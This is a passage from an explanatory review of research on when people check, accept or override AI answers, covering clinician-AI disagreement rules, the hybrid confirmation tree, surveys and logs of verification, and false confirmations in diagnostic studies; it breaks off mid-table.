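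Looking for a flaw in an unwelcome study has the same structure. If she finds a flaw, she has clear evidence, but if she doesn't, she can't be sure what to conclude. People are also better at finding flaws in evidence against their beliefs, so on each occasion she can expect to learn more by examining the unwelcome study. Dorst simulated two groups who began undecided about a claim and always examined whichever study they expected to learn more from. One group was better at spotting flaws in studies that supported the claim, and the other in studies that opposed it. Over time, the two groups' opinions diverged. Dorst calls this a tragedy that unfolds over time, because every step is reasonable, but a person choosing a policy for her whole life would expect to do better by examining both sides evenly.

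*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a forum post, defends the standard view and argues that the puzzle seems special only because Dorst leaves unclear what the person has observed. If she notices hints, she should already have some idea of how often they appear when there is a word and when there isn't. Once she accounts for that, she can no longer predict which way her confidence will move. A commenter adds that anyone who could predict it could be exploited. Suppose a word exists only if a coin lands heads. She is 50% confident of heads now but expects to be 52% confident on average after the search. Someone could buy a bet from her now for 50 cents that pays $1 on heads, and agree now to buy another for 48 cents that pays $1 on tails, to be handed over after the search. They would pay 98 cents and be certain to collect $1. She could refuse today to sell the second bet at that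 price, but it's hard to see why she would if she expects to accept it later. Dorst maintains that such people can't be trapped into a sure loss.

Kelly and Dorst's disagreement matters less for users deciding which AI answers to check. Kelly thinks users should correct for the skew once they know about it, and Dorst accepts that an even-handed policy is more accurate in the long run. Both are reasons to check some agreeing answers, even if each answer alone falls below the threshold.

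### Second opinions only after a disagreement

A hospital that decides when physicians must consult a colleague sets this kind of policy for thousands of patients. *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2022) proposes a "rule of disagreement", under which the physician in charge needs a second opinion from another physician only if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts her.

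Kempt and Nagel's argument is about responsibility more than error rates. Two physicians who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they realise that they need more evidence. An AI system can't do this. If it contradicts a physician, she has to either adopt a diagnosis she can't explain or reject one she can't refute, and she is responsible for the result. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague who gives a conflicting diagnosis and then dies before anyone can ask about it. The physician shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record was. They argue that agreement raises no such difficulty, and that the physician can treat it as confirming evidence from a reliable tool.

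The rule would apply to second opinions that patients or physicians request, and to compulsory ones, such as those in German breast cancer screening. In each case the AI replaces the second physician only when it agrees with the first, so the rule saves more work the more often they agree.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. Two physicians may give the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can find this out only by discussing it. A physician who takes an AI's output as confirmation should be able to say why it confirms her view, but she usually can't see how the AI reached that output. Jongsma and Sand conclude that if disagreements require a second physician, agreements do too. The AI would then make diagnosis slower, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule altogether.

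Jongsma and Sand show that agreement is not proof, but it doesn't follow that agreements need as much checking as disagreements. If the physician's and the system's errors are independent, an agreement carries much less risk than a disagreement, so a hospital with few specialists has good reason to send them the disagreements. Jongsma and Sand's point about reasons matters most when errors are not independent. If the same feature of a scan has misled both the physician and the system, their agreement is little evidence that they are right, and a physician who can't see the system's reasons can't tell that this has happened.

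Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that the debate depends mainly on how common and how harmful false confirmations are, a question that Rosenbacke's thesis examines in clinical decisions. In the worked example, the physician is right 70% of the time and the system 90%, and the physician seeks a second opinion only when the two disagree. If their errors are independent, this rule produces 34 second opinions per 100 patients and misses 3 false confirmations. If they share errors, there are only 24 second opinions, but 8 false confirmations are missed. A hospital that tracked only the number of disagreements would mistake this drop for an improvement in the system.

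Both sides assume that a second physician can settle a disagreement. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, question this with an invented case. A 75-year-old patient with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the physician prefers to monitor the patient without treatment. Treatment works only if it starts promptly, so waiting for a colleague could do harm, and the colleague might recommend a third option. The best choice might also be a compromise, such as a short course of blood thinners. In terms of the threshold, a delay makes checking more harmful, and an inconclusive second opinion makes it less useful.

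### The hybrid confirmation tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure they call the hybrid confirmation tree, which is much like the rule of disagreement. A person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without the AI's help.

For yes-or-no questions, Berger and colleagues give a formula for the tree's accuracy. It assumes that errors are independent and that both people are equally accurate. If each person is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, the tree gives the right answer with probability

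*h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The other two cover cases where only one of them is right and the second person picks the correct side. With the accuracies from the worked example, the terms are 0.63, 0.049 and 0.189, which add up to 0.868. The tree is therefore less accurate than the AI alone, whose accuracy is 0.9.

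The tree is less accurate than the AI alone because the second person, who acts as tiebreaker, is right in only 70% of the disagreements, while the AI is right in 79%. The tree would beat the AI if the tiebreaker were right more than 79% of the time. With a specialist who was right 90% of the time, the tree's accuracy would be 0.936. Similarly, any check helps only if the source is more reliable on the disputed question than the answer it might replace.

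Berger and colleagues mainly compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision, rather than with the AI alone. They used ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people, covering skin cancer, colonoscopy, deepfakes, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of whether offenders would be rearrested. Nobody in these datasets used the tree, so Berger and colleagues calculated what it would have decided by combining judgements that people had made without AI advice.

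The tree was more accurate than advised people in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points. Most of the difference came from disagreements, as the table shows.

| When the AI contradicted the first person | Advised person | Tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: sided with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: rejected the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |

People who received the AI's advice mostly kept their own answers whether or not the AI was right. In four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer this by comparing people who had received advice with people who hadn't. If the person in the worked example behaved the same way, she would be right about 78% of the time with the AI's advice, compared with 90% if she simply accepted it. The tree avoids this problem because the tiebreaker has not already given an answer.

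The same independence reduces accuracy when the AI is wrong. In those cases the tree was about 12 points less accurate than advised people, while it was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. The tiebreakers' low accuracy when the AI was wrong also suggests that people and AI systems share errors, since some cases are hard for both. A first person who had got such a case right would often have done better to keep their answer than to hand the case to a colleague.

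The tree also needs more people, since 22% to 49% of cases required a tiebreaker, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest using the best performers as tiebreakers, because only a minority of cases need one. For people whose unaided accuracy was in the bottom third, the tree did 17 points better than AI advice when the tiebreaker came from the top third, but slightly worse when the tiebreaker also came from the bottom third. The tree also did worse in three of 16 comparisons with people who saw explanations of the AI's answers. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were right only 51% of the time without help and the AI was right 87% of the time. On that task, people would have done better to follow the AI more often than to ask someone else.

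The pooled figures also give a rough test of whether checking only contradictions would have been sound in these datasets. The AI was wrong in 23% of cases. In 13% it was wrong and contradicted the first person, so in about 10% both were wrong. They agreed in roughly 66% of cases, so the AI was wrong in about 15% of its agreeing answers and 38% of its contradicting ones. The reversal didn't occur, at least on average, because people agreed with about 43% of the AI's errors but about 73% of its correct answers. Contradicting answers were therefore the better ones to check. But if missing an error were ten times as bad as making a check, the agreeing answers would have been worth checking too, and the tree accepts all of them.

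## When people check AI answers, as measured

People don't necessarily check AI answers more when the answers contradict their beliefs, even though those are often the better ones to check. Studies that recorded checks, or asked people about them, suggest that some people check nearly everything and others nearly nothing. People often say they check answers that seem wrong to them, but researchers have found it harder to observe them doing so.

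### How often people check

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used chatbots, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively, and 11% said they never did. One respondent wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." That comes close to selective verification, although an answer can also seem wrong because it is muddled or inconsistent. A quarter of respondents said whether they checked depended on how much harm a mistake could do. Another said they were more likely to check when they couldn't judge the answer from their own knowledge, which suggests that people also rely on what they know instead of checking.

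The 38% figure is probably too high. Some respondents who said they always checked also admitted to relying uncritically on a chatbot's summaries. Two larger surveys cited in the same study point to less checking. In the KPMG and University of Melbourne survey, 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In the EY survey, fewer than a third of users regularly checked.

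Checking also appears to be uncommon in logs of what people do. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, and told them nothing about the references. Hover and click rates for the references stayed below 25% on every chatbot and were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students still rated their satisfaction with most of the chatbots above 4 out of 5. In a separate experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants clicked on a source 25% of the time when the answer came with an explanation, and slightly more often when it didn't.

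These rates can't be compared directly with the survey results, because they count clicks while the surveys count people. The click rates also miss other kinds of checks, such as a search in a new tab. When researchers tracked all the pages people opened, they found much more checking.

### People who check everything and people who check nothing

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people a chatbot to help with six obscure multiple-choice questions, on which online sources often disagreed. One was which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The chatbot's answer was already on the screen, and it was either right (Colombia, in this example) or wrong (Venezuela). Each participant saw three right answers and three wrong ones, assigned at random. Participants could open a Google search with a button on each page or use any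 other source. They earned a small bonus for accuracy, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

On a typical question, about 62% of participants opened at least one outside page. Most participants did the same thing on all six questions. Of these, 82 opened pages other than chatbots and AI search summaries every time, and 63 never did. The remaining 54, or 27% of all participants, opened such pages for some questions but not others.

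Yazan and colleagues then estimated what made a person more likely to open one of these non-AI pages. The table converts their estimates into the effect on someone who would otherwise have a 50% chance of opening one.

| Change | Effect on the odds | New chance |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots one standard deviation higher | Divided by 15 | 6% |
| Question seems harder for the chatbot, by one standard deviation | Multiplied by 1.5 | 60% |
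| Chatbot's answer is right instead of wrong | No detectable effect | About 50% |

Trust also made people less likely to consult other AI sources, while perceived difficulty and correctness had no clear effect. People with more trust were more likely to send further messages to the same chatbot, which is a weak check. The chatbot had a neutral version and a warm, emoji-filled one, but neither its tone nor people's familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "prompt" affected whether they checked. People still differed widely after the researchers accounted for all these factors. Someone one standard deviation more inclined than average to open non-AI pages had about 200 times the average person's odds of doing so.

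The effects of trust and difficulty are less certain than they appear in the table. Participants rated both after they had the chance to check, so the associations may partly reflect the effect of checking on the ratings. Someone who had just caught the chatbot in several errors had good reason to report less trust in it, and someone who found a page that contradicted the chatbot might well conclude that the question had been hard for it.

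Participants' descriptions of their own habits don't match the logs. When asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 people described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong. In the logs, about half that many opened non-AI pages on only some of the questions. People may be less selective than they think, or all six questions may have met their conditions for checking. For example, someone who looks up anything obscure would have checked all six, but might still leave most everyday answers unchecked.

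### Why this doesn't settle whether belief matters

These results are evidence against the idea that people decide which answers to check based on whether the answers contradict their beliefs. If they did, we would expect most people to have checked some answers and not others. If their beliefs were reasonably accurate, we would also expect them to have checked wrong answers more often than right ones, because wrong answers would have contradicted those beliefs more often.

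Yazan and colleagues didn't record what participants believed before they saw the chatbot's answer, so we can't tell which answers contradicted their beliefs. Many participants probably had no belief to contradict, since average familiarity with the topics ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Suppose that people who hold a belief check 30% of the answers that agree with it and 70% of those that contradict it, which would be very strong selective verification. Suppose also that their beliefs match 60% of the chatbot's right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. They would then check 46% of the right answers and 62% of the wrong ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. If only one participant in five held a belief about a given question, and the others checked right and wrong answers equally often, the gap across all participants would be about 3 points. The experiment was too small to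 detect a gap of that size reliably.

The gap in checking between right and wrong answers could even be zero if participants' beliefs matched the wrong answers as often as the right ones, however strongly agreement affected checking. Yazan and colleagues chose the wrong answers from common mistakes in search results, and some participants may have shared those mistakes. For example, one question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress, and the chatbot's wrong answer was a mosquito. Many people have heard that mosquitoes cause more human deaths than any other animal, so the wrong answer may have sounded familiar to them.

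People can respond to whether an answer is correct only if something indicates it, such as their own knowledge or a cue on the screen. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, participants who saw how uncertain the model was about its whole answer checked less when the model was right.

The experiment shows that a person's general habits can matter far more than the particular answer, at least for unfamiliar questions. It provides little evidence about questions on which people already have a view.

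### What people say while they work

In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academics think aloud while using chatbots for their own research, and then interviewed them. The participants didn't know until the end that the study was about verification.

These academics often checked an answer because it conflicted with what they knew. Two went back to a source because they thought the chatbot had attributed a claim to the wrong people. They often left an answer unchecked when it fitted what they knew. One participant, looking for research ideas on race and feminist movements, accepted the chatbot's suggestion of intersectionality because she already knew the concept. She planned to look in digital libraries later.

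Participants didn't always check answers that conflicted with their beliefs. Six noticed inaccuracies and accepted them anyway. One saw that a summary had named the wrong version of an AI model and said "it kind of doesn't matter", though she did check what the chatbot told her about the dataset she was trying to understand. This fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against the harm an error could do.

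Lack of prior knowledge also had mixed effects. It made some participants more careful, but others accepted summaries of papers they hadn't read, while checking parts of summaries of papers they knew. People may check least when they know least because they have no view for an answer to contradict, even if they aren't trying to protect a belief.

Several participants put off checking until they needed the information for a paper or thesis. An experiment that stops recording once the person has answered would miss these delayed checks.

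The study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues is the most direct evidence that belief affects checking, but its participants were a small group trained in evaluating sources. It also didn't count how many agreeing and how many contradicting answers each person left unchecked. People thinking aloud may be more likely to explain why they are opening a source than why they aren't, so this method probably records checks more reliably than failures to check.

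Mayerhofer, Capra and Elsweiler (2025), in *Blending Queries and Conversations*, also recorded beliefs. They asked 22 people four yes-or-no health questions, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag. Participants answered each question and rated their confidence from 1 to 7, then looked for information with a chatbot and a web search engine side by side. The chatbot used GPT-3.5, which was already an old model.

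In 17 of the 88 sessions, participants used only the chatbot. They almost never tried to verify its answer, although one asked it for studies. Their average confidence before they started was 3.5, compared with 2.2 in sessions where people used both tools. This is consistent with people checking less when they think they already know the answer. But confidence also varied by question, and people may have felt less need to search on the easier ones. Mayerhofer and colleagues didn't report whether people searched more after the chatbot contradicted them.

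In 22 sessions, participants compared what they found with what they already knew or believed. One said, "Oh look, I was right." Mayerhofer and colleagues classify this comparison as a form of verification, but it adds no new evidence about whether the answer is right.

### Decision time after agreement and contradiction

Unlike Yazan and colleagues, Röthlingshöfer and colleagues recorded what people thought before showing them the AI's answer and controlled whether it matched their view, but gave them no way to check it.

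In one experiment, 81 people read short descriptions of patients' symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A voice assistant then recommended a diagnosis, and participants chose again. Half of the recommendations, selected at random, agreed with the person's first choice, and the other half contradicted it. The researchers had written all the recommendations in advance, with reasons to support each one.

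| | AI agreed | AI contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their diagnosis | 1.2% | 45.7% |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to decide | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

When the AI contradicted them, people who kept their diagnosis lost 0.36 points of confidence, and people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. The average change was small because these changes partly offset each other. Even the people who kept their diagnosis lost much less confidence than people gained when the AI agreed.

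Participants took three seconds longer to decide when the AI contradicted them. This matches the older finding that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs. But participants may have spent the extra time reconsidering the symptoms, looking for a reason to dismiss the recommendation, or simply choosing between two diagnoses. They also did the experiment unsupervised, so they may have been distracted for some of the recorded time.

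The experiment also cannot show whether the extra time helped. The researchers, who are not doctors, didn't treat any diagnosis as correct, so they could not judge whether people were right to change their minds. The results do show that agreement affects how people respond when everything else is the same, which Yazan and colleagues' experiment could not show. They do not show whether people who paused would have opened a source if they could.

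### Where the common claim comes from

Some researchers already treat selective verification as established. Yazan and colleagues write in their introduction that users fail to fact-check results that confirm their beliefs, and cite a study of web search. Later in the paper, they say only that this failure might follow from people's preference for such results.

The study they cite, *Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues, 2025), didn't test either version. Its only support for the claim is a sentence in its review of earlier work that users tend to favour search results that fit their beliefs, which cites four older works, including Nickerson's review of confirmation bias. Favouring a result is also different from not checking it. A person might search because something contradicted her view, and still prefer the results that support it.

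Elsweiler and colleagues tested how the wording of a web search affects people's judgement of misleading news articles. They first reanalysed 765 searches from an earlier experiment, in which people had looked online to decide whether an article was true. People who came to believe a false article tended to reuse words from its headline. They also made fewer searches, an average of 1.5 instead of 1.8, and found less reputable sources. The researchers then used a language model to simulate searches with different wording. Finally, they gave 200 people a search engine and gave most of them a tip on how to use it, such as reading all the results before writing a query. The tips had no clear effect on the quality of the sources people found.

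No one in this study judged an AI's answer. The human participants were all supposed to search, so the study couldn't show when people choose to search. The researchers also didn't compare articles that fitted people's beliefs with articles that didn't.

The study is more useful as evidence of how checks fail. A traveller who pastes a chatbot's claim into a search engine may find pages that repeat it, just as people who searched with a false headline found pages that supported it. On one health question in Mayerhofer and colleagues' study, 59% of participants correctly said before searching that traction doesn't help with lower back pain. After searching, only 14% did, yet participants' average confidence had risen from 2.1 to 5.5. Across all the sessions, people who tried to verify what they found were hardly more likely to be right than those who didn't.

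Other results on whether checking helps are mixed. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more non-AI pages were no more accurate. People who consulted more of the other AI sources overall were more accurate, but they were not noticeably more accurate on the questions where they consulted more of them, so the sources may not have been the reason. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, however, clicking on sources helped people when the model was wrong. The sources in that experiment were mostly accurate and relevant, so a click usually led to the right answer.

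### Experiments that record both beliefs and checks

To test selective verification, researchers need to know what a person believed before seeing the AI's answer and what they then did to check it. Many experiments record only the belief. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants stated a belief, read an AI's response and stated their belief again, with no opportunity to look anything up in between. Other experiments prevent checking on purpose. For *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers told participants not to use Google or textbooks, and excluded one who admitted consulting outside sources. This makes sense in a study of trust, because a participant who looks up the answer no longer has to decide whether to trust the AI, but it means the study can't measure how people choose to check answers.

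Recchia and colleagues come closer to measuring selective verification in their study of how people judge AI answers. Participants estimated the probability of each possible answer, revealed the AI's answer, and estimated the probabilities again. They then researched the question while recording their screens. They knew the AI was usually but not always right, and they weren't allowed to use other AI systems.

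Recordings like these can show whether people search longer or use better sources after an answer contradicts their beliefs. They are less informative about whether people would have searched at all, because research was part of the task. Someone using a chatbot at home has no such instructions and can move on without checking the answer.

| Experiment | Prior belief recorded | Checks recorded | What the researchers varied at random |
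|---|---|---|---|
| Yazan and colleagues | No | Yes | Whether the AI was right, and its tone |
| Röthlingshöfer and colleagues | Yes | No, none possible | Whether the AI agreed |
| Mayerhofer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Neither agreement nor correctness |
| Recchia and colleagues | Yes | Yes, as part of the task | Whether people saw guidelines for judging the answer |

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

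A better test would combine Röthlingshöfer and colleagues' control over agreement with Yazan and colleagues' browser logs. Participants would answer a set of questions and rate their confidence in each answer. Later they would see an AI's answers to the same questions, be free to look things up, and earn a reward for getting the final answer right. The researchers would log every search and page, and the time spent on each. Ideally they would record participants' beliefs several days before showing them the AI's answers, because someone who has just committed to an answer may be more likely to notice a conflict than an ordinary user.

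The effect of agreement on checking is hard to separate from the effect of correctness. On a yes-or-no question, an AI that agrees with someone who is right must also be right. Suppose participants are right on 70% of the questions, and a coin flip decides whether the AI agrees with them. The AI will then be right in 70% of its agreeing answers but only 30% of its contradicting ones. If participants check the contradicting answers more, the only reason might be that wrong answers tend to look less plausible.

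To avoid this, the researchers could choose questions that people get right about half the time and make the AI right on a random 80% of them, whatever the person had said. Out of 100 answers, 40 would be right and agree with the person, 40 would be right and contradict them, 10 would be wrong and agree, and 10 would be wrong and contradict. The AI would be wrong 20% of the time whether it agreed or not.

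The possible explanations would then predict different patterns. The table shows invented checking rates for three of them.

| What drives checking | Right, agrees | Wrong, agrees | Right, contradicts | Wrong, contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal habit only | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| How plausible the answer looks | 30% | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Conflict with prior belief | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |

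Real results would probably mix all three. The researchers should weight the four kinds of answer equally when they compare agreement with contradiction. Otherwise they would mostly be comparing people who started out right with people who started out wrong, because this AI agrees with the first group far more often. People who know a subject well may check less simply because they know it.

Another test is whether checking varies with how confident people were before they saw the answer. If conflict with a belief drives checking, the difference in how often people check contradicting and agreeing answers should be small when they were guessing and larger when they were fairly sure. The difference might shrink again at very high confidence, because people who are certain may dismiss the AI without looking anything up.

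Participants should also answer some questions without the AI. Suppose they look up 40% of the questions they answer alone, 20% of those where the AI agrees with them, and 40% of those where it contradicts them. Contradiction would then have no effect on how much they check, and the whole gap would come from agreement making them check less. Without the questions answered alone, researchers couldn't tell whether agreement reduces checking or contradiction increases it.

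People who check every answer or none would make the effect harder to find. If only 27% of people vary in what they check, as with non-AI pages in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, a 40-point gap among them would be only an 11-point gap overall. The researchers could use questions that differ in topic and stakes, so that more people have a reason to check some answers and not others. For people who check everything, the number of pages they open and the time they spend would show whether they work harder on answers that contradict their beliefs.

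If participants checked contradicting answers more often than agreeing ones, that would not prove they were biased. Checking contradicting answers is often sensible outside the laboratory, and participants might bring the habit with them. In this experiment, however, the AI is wrong equally often whether it agrees with participants or contradicts them. The researchers could tell participants this and reveal the right answer after each question so that they could see it was true. If participants still checked mainly the contradicting answers, a higher risk of error could no longer justify it.

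## Which AI answers people accept and which they override

Most experiments on AI advice record whether people accept an answer, not whether they check it. They still show how much less often people accept an answer that contradicts their own view, and the results vary widely. In one study, clinicians kept their own view in about two-thirds of their disagreements with an AI, while in another they gave it up in about four-fifths.

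### Professionals who prefer agreeing advice

Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases with assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants had more trust in recommendations that matched their own diagnosis and were more inclined to accept them. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their judgement. The study measured acceptance by how likely participants said they were to follow the advice, so the results describe intentions about an invented patient.

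Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *'Just like I thought'*, found the same preference among 124 Dutch police officers. The officers read up to three scenarios each, 294 in total, in which a mock AI system advised them on closing off the area around a crime. The researchers varied whether the advice matched the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. Officers trusted and followed the advice more when it matched their intuition, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

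Both results fit confirmation bias, but competent professionals who merely gave their own judgement reasonable weight would produce them too.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied a related pattern they call selective adherence, in which people follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the group concerned. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found it only in the second, where people treated advice from a human expert the same way, so the preference wasn't specific to algorithms. The third experiment was with civil servants, shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system, which may have made them more careful.

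In *It's only fair when I think it's fair*, Zipperling, Deck and colleagues (2025) looked at gender bias instead. Participants decided whether ten people should get credit, saw an AI's recommendation for each, and decided again. They overrode the AI less, and thought it was fairer, when its gap in approval rates between men and women was similar to their own. They may have overridden it less partly because an AI that approves men and women at the same rates as a participant probably also agrees with her about more of the individual applicants, which leaves her fewer recommendations to override.

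### Pathologists estimating tumour cells

Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, measured how much weight experts gave to AI advice on a numerical task. Twenty-eight experts, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they estimated again with a real AI model's output on the screen.

The first analysis covered cases where the expert's two estimates and the AI's all erred in the same direction. For every extra point between the AI's estimate and the expert's first, the final estimate was about 0.61 points further from the AI's. As Rosbach and colleagues recognise, this need not be bias. An expert who treats near and distant advice alike, always moving 39% of the way towards the AI, would produce the same pattern. She would end up 6.1 points from the AI's estimate if she started 10 points away,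 and 24.4 points from it if she started 40 points away.

Rosbach and colleagues therefore estimated the weights separately for advice that was close to the expert's first estimate and advice that was not.

| | AI within 15 points | AI more than 15 points away |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the expert's first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
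| Average share of the distance moved towards the AI | 55% | 49% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The experts gave more weight to the AI when its answer was close to what they already thought, but how much more is less certain. The analysis includes only judgements that were wrong both before and after the expert saw the AI's answer, and for close advice, only those where the AI was wrong in the same direction. Selecting cases by their outcome can inflate the weight experts appear to give the AI. When the expert's first estimate and the AI's are close, it is also hard to tell which one the final estimate followed. The simpler measure, how far the experts moved, differs by only six percentage points. The experts were more confident after close advice, but this may be partly because those images were easier, since people's estimates tend to match on easy images.

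For half of the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. Across all the images, they moved 55% of the way towards the AI under time pressure and 49% without it. The figure of 0.61 split into 0.56 with the countdown and 0.65 without it. Rosbach and colleagues took this as a sign that time pressure weakened confirmation bias, though they didn't test whether the difference was due to chance. But the countdown may simply have made the experts defer more to all advice, near or distant, which would also lower the figure. An expert who moves 35% of the way towards the AI leaves 65% of the distance, and one who moves 44% of the way leaves 56%.

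### How common false confirmation is

A preference for advice that agrees with us does the most harm when we and the AI have made the same mistake. Rosenbacke asked 11 physicians to diagnose recurrent ear infections in children, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with an explanation as well. They made 330 diagnoses while talking through their reasoning. False confirmations, where the AI agreed with a wrong diagnosis, accounted for over two-thirds of all errors. According to Rosbach and colleagues, almost none of the physicians revised a wrong diagnosis once the AI had confirmed it.

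Eleven physicians are too few to establish how common these errors are in general. The 330 diagnoses are not independent, because each physician made 30 of them. If all the physicians saw the same patients, one misleading case could have produced 11 false confirmations in every round with AI.

Rosenbacke and two co-authors then reanalysed 4,512 melanoma diagnoses by 109 clinicians and again found a large proportion of false confirmations. Wies and colleagues, who had worked on the original melanoma study, replied with full counts for the 1,508 diagnoses in which clinicians saw an AI's answer with an explanation. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) allows a similar count. In that trial, 22 endoscopists watched videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, and judged whether abnormal growth was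 present.

| | Melanoma (1,508 diagnoses) | Barrett's oesophagus (1,034 diagnoses) |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before seeing the AI's answer | 509 | 324 |
| Errors after seeing it | 413 | 264 |
| – True conflict (wrong person rejects right AI) | 160 (39%) | 154 (58%) |
| – False confirmation (both wrong, person keeps answer) | 131 (32%) | 79 (30%) |
| – False conflict (right person follows wrong AI) | 64 (15%) | 20 (8%) |
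| – True confirmation (both right, person changes answer) | 58 (14%) | 11 (4%) |

The most common error in both studies was rejecting a correct answer from the AI. False confirmations made up just under a third of the errors in each study, less than half the share that Rosenbacke found among 11 physicians.

The share of errors that are false confirmations can mislead, because it depends on how many other errors people make. If the clinicians in the melanoma study had accepted every right answer that contradicted them, they would have made none of the 160 true conflict errors. That would have cut total errors to 253 and raised the share of false confirmations to 52%, even though their number stayed at 131. The rate of false confirmations per diagnosis is a better guide, and it was 8.7% for melanoma and 7.6% for Barrett's oesophagus.

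A false confirmation begins with a person who is already wrong, so the AI doesn't cause the original mistake, but its agreement may stop the person from correcting it. In the melanoma study, the clinicians and the AI were both wrong in 150 cases. When the clinicians saw the lesions again at least two weeks later, with the AI's answer, they changed 19 of the 150 diagnoses, or 13%. If they would have changed 30%, or 45 diagnoses, on a second look without AI, its agreement prevented 26 corrections, but if they would have changed only 13%, it prevented none. To find out, researchers would need clinicians to diagnose the same lesions twice without help.

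In false conflicts, the AI's answer turns a right diagnosis into a wrong one. Rosenbacke writes that these new errors cancelled most of the gains from the AI's corrections, but the loss looks smaller in the counts from Wies and colleagues. Clinicians corrected 199 wrong diagnoses after the AI rightly contradicted them, and the 64 false conflicts offset about a third of that. New errors offset more than half of all corrections only if they include the 58 cases in which clinicians abandoned a right diagnosis that the AI had supported, and errors still fell by 96 overall.

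### When people accept contradicting answers

Clinicians deferred to the AI much more often in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026). Three professors and ten residents diagnosed 100 ear images, then diagnosed them again three months later with an AI's predictions. The AI contradicted their first diagnosis of the main disease in 499 of 1,300 readings, and they accepted its answer in 395 of these (79.2%). The AI gave only a label for each image, with no explanation or confidence score.

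The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where clinicians accepted the AI's answer and in 32% of those where they rejected it. The AI was wrong on five of the 100 images, so the 13 clinicians could make at most 65 false confirmations in 1,300 readings.

The 79.2% probably overstates the AI's influence, because some clinicians would have changed their minds after three months anyway. In 33 readings, they dropped a right diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it, which Yi and colleagues attribute to ordinary variation in how a clinician reads the same image. Clinicians may change wrong diagnoses even more often than right ones, and some of the new diagnoses would have matched the AI's without its help.

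People without medical training also often drop their own view for an AI's. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 304 people judged factual claims and controversial opinions before and after reading an AI's response. They switched to the AI's side after 21% of responses. The AI had disagreed with them in only about 43% of cases, so they switched in nearly half of the cases where they could. After another 9% of responses, they kept their side but became less sure.

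Participants switched to the AI's answer more often on facts than on opinions. The AI was always right on the factual claims, although participants didn't know this, so switching raised their accuracy from 63% to 80%. On the opinions, which had no right answer, the share of participants who agreed with the AI rose from 50% to 65%.

Political identity might be expected to make people more resistant to AI answers that contradict their beliefs. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines from 1 to 5, discussed the headlines with a fact-checking chatbot, and rated them again. There were two chatbots, one that drew on left-leaning news outlets and took a left-leaning perspective, and a right-leaning equivalent. In the first of two experiments, everyone used both. In the second, participants chose one,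 and most chose the one that shared their politics.

| Headline and chatbot's verdict | Average change in trust, experiment 1 | Average change in trust, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, chatbot said true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
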